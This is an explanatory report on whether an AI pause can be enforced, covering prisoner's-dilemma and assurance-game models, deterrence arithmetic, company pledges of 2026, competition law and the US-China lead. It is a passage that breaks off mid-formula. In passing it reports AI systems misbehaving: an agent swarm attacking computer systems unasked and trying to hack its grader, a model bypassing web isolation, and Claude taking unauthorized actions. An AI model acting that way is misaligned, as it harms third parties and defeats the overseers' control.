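# Deterring defection from an international AI pause, and why pausing alone is judged ineffective

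## Why one party's pause is said not to help

An AI pause halts work on making the most advanced artificial intelligence models more capable, either for a set time or until the parties meet some condition. Supporters want to give researchers time to study how to keep such systems under control, and governments time to prepare. A few companies, chiefly in the United States and China, do most of the work that a pause would halt. Many company leaders and government officials give the same reason for not stopping: a party that pauses alone loses its position without reducing the danger.

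The claim is made about both companies and states. A company that pauses, the argument goes, loses its lead to a less careful one. Staff of several leading developers argued this in a July 2026 petition, citing "intense competitive pressure", as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made the argument about states in 2025, objecting that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes this line in order to dispute it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that stands still while its rival advances loses security by definition. The formula has no term for a catastrophe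 that hits both countries, so it cannot be used to judge whether that loss is worth bearing.

Both forms of the argument conflate the claim that a lone pause hurts the party that pauses with the claim that it does nothing to reduce the danger. The first claim has much better support.

### Four outcomes

Two parties, A and B, each choose to pause or to race without knowing what the other will choose. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the following payoffs to represent the view they oppose. A's payoff comes first in each cell, and the numbers only show how each party ranks the outcomes.

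| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A mutual promise to pause does not solve it, because each side still gains by defecting, that is, by breaking the pause while the other keeps to it.

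If the lone racer's payoff falls from 4 to 2, perhaps because a rushed system might escape its makers' control, A prefers to do whatever B does. Both pausing and both racing are then stable outcomes, and which one the parties reach depends on what each expects of the other. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call it a trust dilemma and argue that the contest for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) has this form, because if the winner really would gain a decisive military advantage, the race itself brings a high risk of great-power war and of losing control of the technology.

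Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum come close to the same conclusion. They lower the payoff of a mutual race to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the payoff of racing alone to 3 because a lead may not bring domination. Racing alone then has the same payoff as a mutual pause. But in their revised table racing still never does worse than pausing, so a party with any doubt that its rival will pause would race.

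What decides which game the parties are in? Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, derive an exact condition. Two countries work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking on most tasks of economic or military value. Each picks a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The country that finishes first receives A and the other receives B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates finishes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c for the added risk. Accelerating against a rival that holds back therefore changes a country's expected payoff by

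(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when a country gains more by accelerating than it loses from the added shared risk. When the loss is larger, mutual restraint is also stable. If first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and the slower country has a 20 percent chance of winning, then accelerating while the other country holds back raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent. That gain is worth 0.3 × 8, or 2.4, so mutual restraint is stable only if the expected loss from the added risk is greater than 2.4.

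*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post of August 2026, gives the probability of disaster at which racing against a paused rival becomes a bad bet. If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, that probability is 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the probability is 1 percent. These thresholds are low, and several heads of AI companies have publicly given risk estimates above 10 percent. It is much harder to know whether the governments in question weigh victory and disaster in anything like this way.

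The two games need different remedies. In an assurance game, a party races out of fear, and good evidence that the other side has stopped removes that fear. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same evidence doesn't help, because a party gains most from cheating when its rival has certainly stopped, so cheating has to be penalized. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate verification from enforcement for this reason, since verification supplies information while enforcement changes payoffs. Neither government knows the other's private estimate of the risk, so neither can be sure which game its rival thinks it is playing. This is a reason to want penalties even where reassurance might have been enough.

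A lone pause can still be rational under some assumptions, above all for a party with a long lead. It never benefits a country in the RAND model, but only because Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries bear the full cost c as soon as one accelerates. Roussel and colleagues assume instead that the risk depends on how careful the winner is. In their model, racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, and a state that pauses may still come first. If two states are evenly matched in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, each prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival once it counts loss of control as about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. To prefer pausing while its rival races, it must count loss of control as more than about 8.9 times as bad. This second figure drops to roughly 1 for a leader that would win nine times in ten at equal pace. However,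 the pausing state in this model has not fully stopped, since it keeps an 18 percent chance of winning from an even start.

A pause by the leader may also make the follower more likely to use a risky technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, presents a model in which a lagging state that is only moderately hostile does not use such a technology unless it catches up with the leader. Catching up is easier if the leader has paused.

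### When cheating stops paying

Take a party for which keeping to the pause is worth 6. Cheating is worth 10 if nobody answers it. If the others catch it in time and go back to work themselves, the cheat is in an ordinary race again, and that is worth 2. Let p be the chance that they do catch it in time. The expected value of cheating is

10(1 − p) + 2p = 10 − 8p,

which falls below 6 once p is greater than one half. Now suppose the others also impose a penalty, such as trade sanctions, that brings the payoff of a cheat they catch down from 2 to −6. The expected value becomes 10 − 16p, and a chance of one quarter is enough. In general, if unanswered cheating is worth G, compliance H and cheating that the others catch in time K, cheating stops paying when

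p > (G − H) / (G − K).

Penalties can make up for weak inspection, but less and less as the prize grows. If an unanswered sprint to superintelligence is worth 100 instead of 10, the other parties need a 96 percent chance of catching it without the penalty and an 89 percent chance with it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this objection without numbers in 2024, in a passage reproduced in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. He argued that "breakout", a defector's sprint to a decisive capability before anyone can respond, would be too easy and too tempting for arms control to last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) solves a fuller version of the condition that includes the price of inspection.

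The probability p depends on four conditions: the other parties must detect the cheating, have enough time left to act, have a response that works, and be willing to use it. If any one of these is missing, the cheater gains the full 10. If each condition holds with a probability of 80 percent, independently of the rest, the chance that all four hold is only 41 percent, which is too low to deter cheating in the first example but high enough in the second.

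Arms control specialists studied this problem long before it was applied to AI. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, written for RAND in 1960, Fred Iklé argued that the risk of detection does not deter a violator who expects to come out ahead anyway. He examined world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. Restoring that situation corresponds to the payoff of 2 in the example, and only the measures that go further bring the payoff down to −6. In *Foreign Affairs* in 1961, Iklé asked "after detection—what?", which Roberts, in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, calls the fundamental question about compliance. A working paper from Deep Cuts, a group of arms control experts, calls the response to violations probably the weakest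 part of verification regimes and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

Time may be the hardest of the four for AI. One test of a verifiable treaty in the Foreign Service Journal (2009) is whether remedies can come soon enough to reverse the damage. Hunter Ash, a critic of AI treaties whom the August 2026 post also quotes, doubts that they could. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and its enemy can retaliate after a strike. With AGI, he argues, building and firing are the same act, so retaliation comes too late. He concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is well above 50 percent. That figure is right only if disaster would be no worse than victory would be good. His point about timing still holds, because a response to a secret AI project has to arrive before the project succeeds.

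The compliant side's ability to restart quickly helps deter defection from a pause. If the parties can resume work overnight, any of them could defect overnight, but *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that the injured party can abandon the agreement just as quickly, which makes it difficult for a defector to build a large lead.

Repetition can also help. Abraham and colleagues let their two countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, under the threat that one defection ends restraint for good. This threat can deter both countries from defecting if each round is unlikely to be the last and mutual restraint leaves them better off in the meantime than mutual racing. It works only if they can detect cheating, and it weakens as AGI gets closer because they have less time left to benefit from restraint.

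### Competitors and what they know

Detection means learning what a rival is doing, and the formal literature on AI races began with a warning about having that knowledge. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as planned, which is worth 1 to the winner. Otherwise there is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the "enmity" between teams to a losing team, so at full enmity it is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than skimping on safety does.

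With full enmity and μ set at 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The first row shows the effect of numbers most clearly. A team that trims its safety a little gains a slightly better chance of winning, but gives up some safety in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n teams, those are only one case in n, so each team loses less by being careless as the number of teams grows. When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader cuts its safety to stay ahead of a close rival but has no need to if the gap is wide. Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions to both patterns. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams reduce the danger,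 because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. Where enmity is low and skill counts for little, making everyone's capability public can be safer than keeping it private.

The same formulas count against the stronger half of the claim about pausing alone, that the danger stays the same. If one of the five teams quits, it gives up its chance of winning, but the risk falls from 60 to 50 percent in the first row of the table and from 67 to 61 percent in the last. A company could fairly reply that the teams in the model are all equally prone to cut corners, whereas in practice the careful team would be the one to leave.

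Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption for a race between two states. In their model, a lead only raises the odds of winning, and a parameter called decisiveness sets by how much. Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because states gain little by cutting corners when the outcome is mostly luck. They also found that public information about capabilities is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high, above about 6 on their scale in the main example. Below that, the benefit of showing laggards that they are too far behind for racing to be worthwhile outweighs the harm of showing close rivals how close they are.

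The historical cases fit this argument, though they are offered as illustrations rather than tests. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted of missiles it did not have, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. The United States rushed to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Credible disclosure of the real Soviet numbers might have prevented that race. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, showed Washington that its rival was just ahead and set off a rush to catch up.

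Neither model includes an agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that under an agreement information would have another use, because states could make their own restraint depend on what they see the other doing. The content of an inspection report therefore matters for a pause. A nervous government needs evidence that a rival's data centres have stopped training new models in order to keep its own idle. But if the report also shows that the rival was two months behind when it stopped, that is the sort of knowledge that makes both sides cut corners in a decisive race.

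## The AI companies' conditional pledges and short pauses of 2026

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used to have a rule that could have made it pause alone. In 2023 it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risk that specified the safeguards needed at each level of model capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level, regardless of what its rivals were doing.

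Anthropic dropped the rule on 24 February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, it argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever others do from a more ambitious set it recommends to the whole industry. It aims to follow the ambitious set only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

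Many people who follow Anthropic closely saw this as a broken promise, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Others doubt that Anthropic ever promised to stop alone. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader noted that an earlier essay on commitments of this kind had allowed for "escape clauses". Another replied that the essay also mentioned delaying development "if needed", and that it would be odd to read into those words an unstated exception for when rivals do not delay. In either case, Anthropic wrote the rule and withdrew it on its own authority, and the main consequence was criticism. Rivals can weigh this precedent when deciding how far to trust Anthropic's later pledges.

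Anthropic set out its new position most fully in June, in *When AI builds itself*. The paper discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their more capable successors. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May. Anthropic thought it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing down or pausing, and wrote that it expected to do one or the other itself if its closest rivals verifiably did so too. This is a forecast of the company's own behaviour, and it depends on verification systems that nobody has yet built.

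Anthropic argued that pausing alone would do little and could do harm. It said a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider public deliberation that is missing. If the slowdown let the least cautious developers catch up, it might leave everyone less safe. Anthropic warned that a joint pause would be vulnerable to defection, because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, the chips and data have many other uses, and whoever secretly continued could take the lead. The parties would also have to agree in advance on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides.

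If every developer makes a conditional pledge to stop once the others have stopped, they can all keep their promises and go on racing, because nobody's condition is ever met. In an assurance game, each side can learn from such pledges that the other would prefer restraint, but the pledges alone do not produce it. Somebody has to stop first, or an outside authority has to set a date for everyone to stop. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was not offering a matching pledge at the time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company had argued for a different approach in a report published a day before Anthropic's.

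### Pacing instead of pausing

The proposals of late summer were milder. Employees of several developers published the petition *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, though "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Developers would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

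Amodei gave two reasons for the change. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next ones. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that an extra year or two would now be valuable, whereas a pause in 2023 would have given people time they could not use, because the models were then too weak to study for deception or loss of control.

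His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

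Anthropic adopted only the first step unilaterally. Amodei named METR, a research group that tests AI systems, as a possible evaluator, and compared the arrangement to the supervisors that some bank regulators place inside banks. Embedded evaluators improve the chance of detection because someone who works among the staff can notice a training run that the company has not announced. But detection deters only if the evaluator is allowed to tell someone who can respond, and Anthropic's evaluators cannot reveal what happens inside a rival that has none.

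Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind voiced support on the same day. David Sacks, an investor who had been President Trump's AI adviser, challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for government. If four of the leading developers agreed that progress was too fast, each could have slowed its own work the next morning without a law. But each needed some assurance that the other three would also slow down, and public statements of support didn't provide it.

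What the companies signed at the White House on 29 September was less than Amodei had proposed. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, lists the signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: the heads of Nvidia, Google, Meta and Anthropic, Elon Musk, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They endorsed four practices:

- internal controls that track dangerous capabilities, test whether models meet safety requirements and block cyberattacks,
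- a dedicated team to run those controls,
- an external auditor to check that they work, and
- an independent board committee to oversee the team and read the auditor's reports.

Several of the companies already followed some of the four practices, none of which limits how fast anyone may improve a model. The signatories also declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is nearly the opposite of a joint commitment on pace. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

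The Accord is still somewhat useful for a later agreement. Company representatives are to meet regularly to work out standards, and an outside auditor is a small step towards the evaluators in Amodei's plan. But an auditor who checks that a company's controls work may learn nothing about how fast its research is moving, which is what the other parties to a pause would most want to know.

### What the companies stopped

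While the companies were discussing joint restraint, two of them paused some of their work on their own. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Axios reported the pause and a plan to rewrite the company's safety rules. That month OpenAI also disclosed that the model behind the Hugging Face breach had, as Deutscher puts it, bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

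Two weeks later, on 1 September, Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had halted part of its training. Anthropic had earlier said that it would not need to pause as long as its safety guardrails were followed. Within two weeks of the report, Amodei published his essay and offered to let evaluators in.

OpenAI made the next and largest stop, suspending the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI reported that frontier training now runs without a live internet connection and that its strongest models continually test the barriers around that training. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI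 also began requiring a written safety argument and a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

No rival is known to have paused in solidarity. When Brockman signed the Accord, OpenAI's best models were paused, while the other signatories' laboratories were still running. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused because its own system had misbehaved, and neither made its pause conditional on anyone else's.

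These episodes show that a frontier developer can pause alone despite competition. It can suspend expensive work at short notice, use the time to repair something, and resume within two weeks. OpenAI stopped twice in about six weeks, so the first pause evidently did not harm the company enough to make it rule out another.

A pause of several months would raise problems that these short ones could not test. A company can tell when it has fixed a leaky barrier, but it has no clear end date if it is waiting for researchers to learn how to control much stronger models, or for governments to agree on rules. It may also have to defend the stoppage to investors every week. The competitive threat grows with time as well. If a rival is a month behind, an 11-day pause leaves the leader in front, but a six-month pause probably doesn't. The companies also had a self-interested reason for the short pauses,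 since a model that breaks out of its test environment endangers its owner first. That motive is weaker when a model behaves well in the laboratory and the danger lies in what its successors might do.

The short pauses also lacked anything like the checks that an agreement would need. Outsiders learned about them mostly from the companies and the press. No competitor was relying on OpenAI to keep its training runs off, so restarting early would not have broken an agreement or forced rivals to decide how to respond.

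Anthropic's measures of 30 November were a deliberate attempt to slow progress rather than a repair. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Michael Parekh (2026) noted in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Anthropic had also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company also adopted, "as an experiment", a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

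A halt to releases keeps a risky product away from the public, but the developer can still use the model in its own research, and recursive self-improvement takes place inside the company. A halt to releases is therefore not a pause by the definition used here. The waiting period comes closer to addressing the source of the acceleration, but it lasts only two weeks at a time.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how much such steps slow AI development. He considers two milestones, the point when AI fully automates AI research and the point when it can do nearly all white-collar work.

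| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the acceleration | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for a law | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide ranges, and the figures for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Postponing the training run achieves far less. Lifland's group calculates that a six-week delay, with research continuing, sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The setback is much shorter than the delay because researchers keep finding better methods and can apply them when the run begins. A party to a treaty that counted only training runs could therefore comply fully and lose very little.

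Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing about the 14 days. He had compared the September plan to a driver near the edge of a canyon in thick fog slowing from 90 km/h to 50, and he wrote that the new offer was more like slowing to 85. He supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of the self-improving process from the capabilities he fears. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because a company can continue its research with the previous model during each wait.

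Investors seem to have taken the measures calmly. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day, according to Parekh. This suggests that a small amount of restraint need not frighten investors. But they would presumably have reacted differently if they had expected Anthropic to fall behind its competitors, so the rise also suggests that the company had given up little.

### The case for stopping alone

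Anthropic's claim that a lone pause achieves little is easiest to defend if one counts only the direct effect. If the leader stops and everyone else continues, the frontier stands still until the nearest follower catches up, then advances at the follower's speed. The direct delay is therefore roughly the follower's catch-up time. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous forum writer doubts that Anthropic will end up with even a month's lead to use this way. A company in second place would delay the frontier by even less.

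Critics answer that the indirect effects matter most. If a developer gave up revenue because it considered its own technology too dangerous, that warning would be harder to dismiss than an essay. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that appeals are powerless against competition. He cites the 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. The letter called for a six-month halt and attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused. Signing a letter requires no sacrifice, however, so its failure is weak evidence of how governments would react if a leading company shut down its most valuable research.

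Lifland applies the argument to states. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Under this plan, a lone pause has to last long enough for China to notice and respond, but it must be short enough, or the US lead large enough, for the United States to recover if China does not respond.

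The strongest evidence that one company's conduct can change another's comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which describes a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies that lost out why. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He considers these effects very strong and believes that people underestimate them. If he is right, it is unclear why pausing would be the one practice that didn't influence other companies, especially when employees at rival companies had signed a petition for a slower pace four months earlier.

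Amodei has a good reply to this. He holds that a company has more influence on others when it leads, so a long pause would use up the influence that was meant to make it work. The practices that have spread so far also carried little competitive risk. A rival can hire an auditor and keep its place in the race, but it can't copy a six-month halt without risking that place. The Accord endorsed outside auditors 17 days after Anthropic offered to admit evaluators. This may reflect the influence Amodei describes, although the White House was also involved, but it is weak evidence that anyone would follow a riskier example.

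The two sides differ mainly over a few quantities, which can be put into a small calculation with invented numbers. Say that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if the careful company leads and 15 percent if a rival does. A long lone pause lowers the careful company's chance of leading from 60 to 30 percent. If nobody follows, the overall risk rises by 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 percentage points. If the others do follow, the joint slowdown reduces the risk by 5 points. With s as the chance that they follow, the pause lowers the expected risk when

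5s > 1.5(1 − s),

which is true once s exceeds about 23 percent. A two-week pause that costs the company only 5 points of its chance of leading needs a chance of less than 5 percent. Short pauses are thus a cheap way to find out whether anyone will follow, but their cheapness also makes them less persuasive. Someone who thinks that the rivals are far more reckless than the careful company should ask for much better odds. Someone who sees little difference between the developers should be willing to try almost at once, because hardly anything is lost when the front-runner changes.

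This last point is awkward for Anthropic because some of its critics do not regard it as the careful company. On 18 November the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) singled the company out for work that its own leaders describe as dangerous when done too fast.

A lone pause might also make other companies' refusal to stop visible. While every company is racing, each can say it would stop if the others did, and nobody can test that claim. Once one company has stopped and let inspectors in, the rest have to match it, give a new reason for continuing, or say nothing. With five or six serious developers, the pressure is weak at first because each company still racing can point to the others, but it grows as more of them stop. Anthropic is in a good position to go first because it has already invited evaluators in,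 and a halt confirmed by outsiders would meet half of its own June condition for everyone else.

Whether Anthropic would match a rival's halt is less certain than it was in June. In the second essay Amodei wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. A verified halt by all rivals, including Chinese ones, would remove only the first reason. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently" about safety, "we would stop". Unlike the scaling policy, this is an unconditional promise to pause alone, but the trigger is a belief held inside the company, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has been met.

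The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), suggests a narrower form of lone restraint. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. Howard reasons that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. That conclusion seems hasty, because a competitor with access to the top model could use it to build a better one and take first place. The new leader would then have to hold back, so the rule would slow each leader while speeding up its competitors. Howard wants wider access to the technology and does not favour a slowdown. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies the same restriction to its newest model.

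### Competition law and the missing penalties

A contract between the companies is the obvious solution if lone pauses are too weak and conditional pledges leave everyone waiting, but it may be illegal in the United States. Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they need government support. Felstead explains the legal difficulty in detail.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They condemn a few kinds without considering the justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. A joint pause takes this form, because competitors promise one another not to develop or sell certain products for a while.

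The legal risk depends on how the parties design the pause. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities, stops work when a model fails and notifies the other developers, who then stop work on similar models until the problem is under control. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure alone, there is no agreement and little legal risk. The risk is greatest if they sign a formal pact. It is intermediate if each developer makes a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This arrangement is easier to defend than a pact, but one developer's failed test still reduces another's output, and a court might treat the separate contracts as a single agreement.

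Clear commitments, duties to notify, inspections and penalties would deter companies from defecting from the pact, but they are also the best evidence for the prosecution, because they show that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A vague understanding is safer in court, but it gives a company much less reason to believe that the others will keep to it.

A safety defence might not succeed either. In 1978, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court called this an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, since most of the people at risk are not the companies' customers. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years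 of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and state attorneys general who are not bound by any federal leniency. Many would advise against signing even if they expected to win.

This gives pausing alone an advantage that its opponents rarely mention. A company can stop without anyone's permission, and if its rivals independently do the same, they still have not made an agreement. The same fact explains why the 2026 pledges impose so few consequences on companies that break them.

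| Pledge | Condition | Who would notice a breach | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June statement | Others near the frontier verifiably stop | Nobody yet | None stated |
| Scaling policy's ambitious safeguards | Anthropic is confident that others comply | Chiefly Anthropic | Voluntary policy, open to revision |
| Embedded evaluators | None | The evaluators | A report of the incident |
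| White House Accord | None | An auditor and a board committee | None in law |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | None | Evaluators, if it is part of their task | None stated |

*Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) describes the Accord as "morally binding", with room for later legislation. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. For now, a signatory that ignores it faces embarrassment. In a joint pause, the others could also resume work, as Anthropic could under its conditional pledges. That would only return a cheat to the ordinary race, and one that had used the pause to get ahead would keep part of its lead.

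A statute would address both the legal obstacle and the missing penalty. Companies that stop because the law requires it are not conspiring, as Felstead points out, and a legislature can punish a breach with fines or closure. As a smaller remedy, he suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce competition law, issue guidelines on when they would weigh the merits of a safety pause instead of condemning it outright. These guidelines would reassure companies about federal prosecution, but not about private lawsuits or state enforcement.

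Amodei's second essay outlines such a statute. The statute would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would impose the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. The government could block dangerous models both before release and inside the company. Anthropic has promised a fuller framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

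Lifland supports most of this but disagrees about what the law should measure. Amodei would hold back a model whose safeguards have not kept up with its capabilities, while Lifland prefers to cap the compute a company may spend on AI research. He worries that the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle whether a given model is safe enough, so officials would face one contested judgement after another. The difference matters considerably for deterrence, because an inspector can compare a company's chip use with a number and a rival can understand the result, whereas a company accused of releasing an unsafe model can always find experts who disagree.

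Either version would bind only developers subject to American law. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than the United States' lead over China would allow, so he considers an international agreement probably necessary. Amodei appears to expect that the right domestic choices could achieve most of the reduction in risk.

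## The United States slowing down while China continues

Amodei thinks domestic rules can slow AI only for a limited time. In his September essay, he argued that companies in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more than that, he expects the Chinese projects to pull ahead, which he calls a "grave danger" because Beijing could then dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never explains what the lead is in. He argues that a higher place on a leaderboard changes little between two countries compared with an ability to mount cyberattacks that the other side can't detect or counter.

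Under Amodei's limit, a country that is six months ahead can lose six months without falling behind. Whether that is right depends on how large the lead is and how fast China would advance if the United States stopped.

### The size of the lead

Recent estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI range from about four months to about nine. A Mozilla report put China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the gap could reach nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state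 media outlet China Daily, gives a performance gap of about 3 percent, the lowest on record. Converting that percentage into months would require knowing how fast the scores are rising.

The American lead in compute is much wider. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a ratio of ten to one.

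*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that what matters is how far behind Chinese models would be if the United States slowed down. It divides Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models. If American models stopped improving, Chinese developers would soon have less to learn from them.

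### How long a halted leader stays ahead

The economist Gan turns a similar distinction into a formula. A follower moves forward by its own research, at speed a, and by diffusion, meaning whatever it copies or learns from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the gap G each month, so the follower's total speed is

a + δG.

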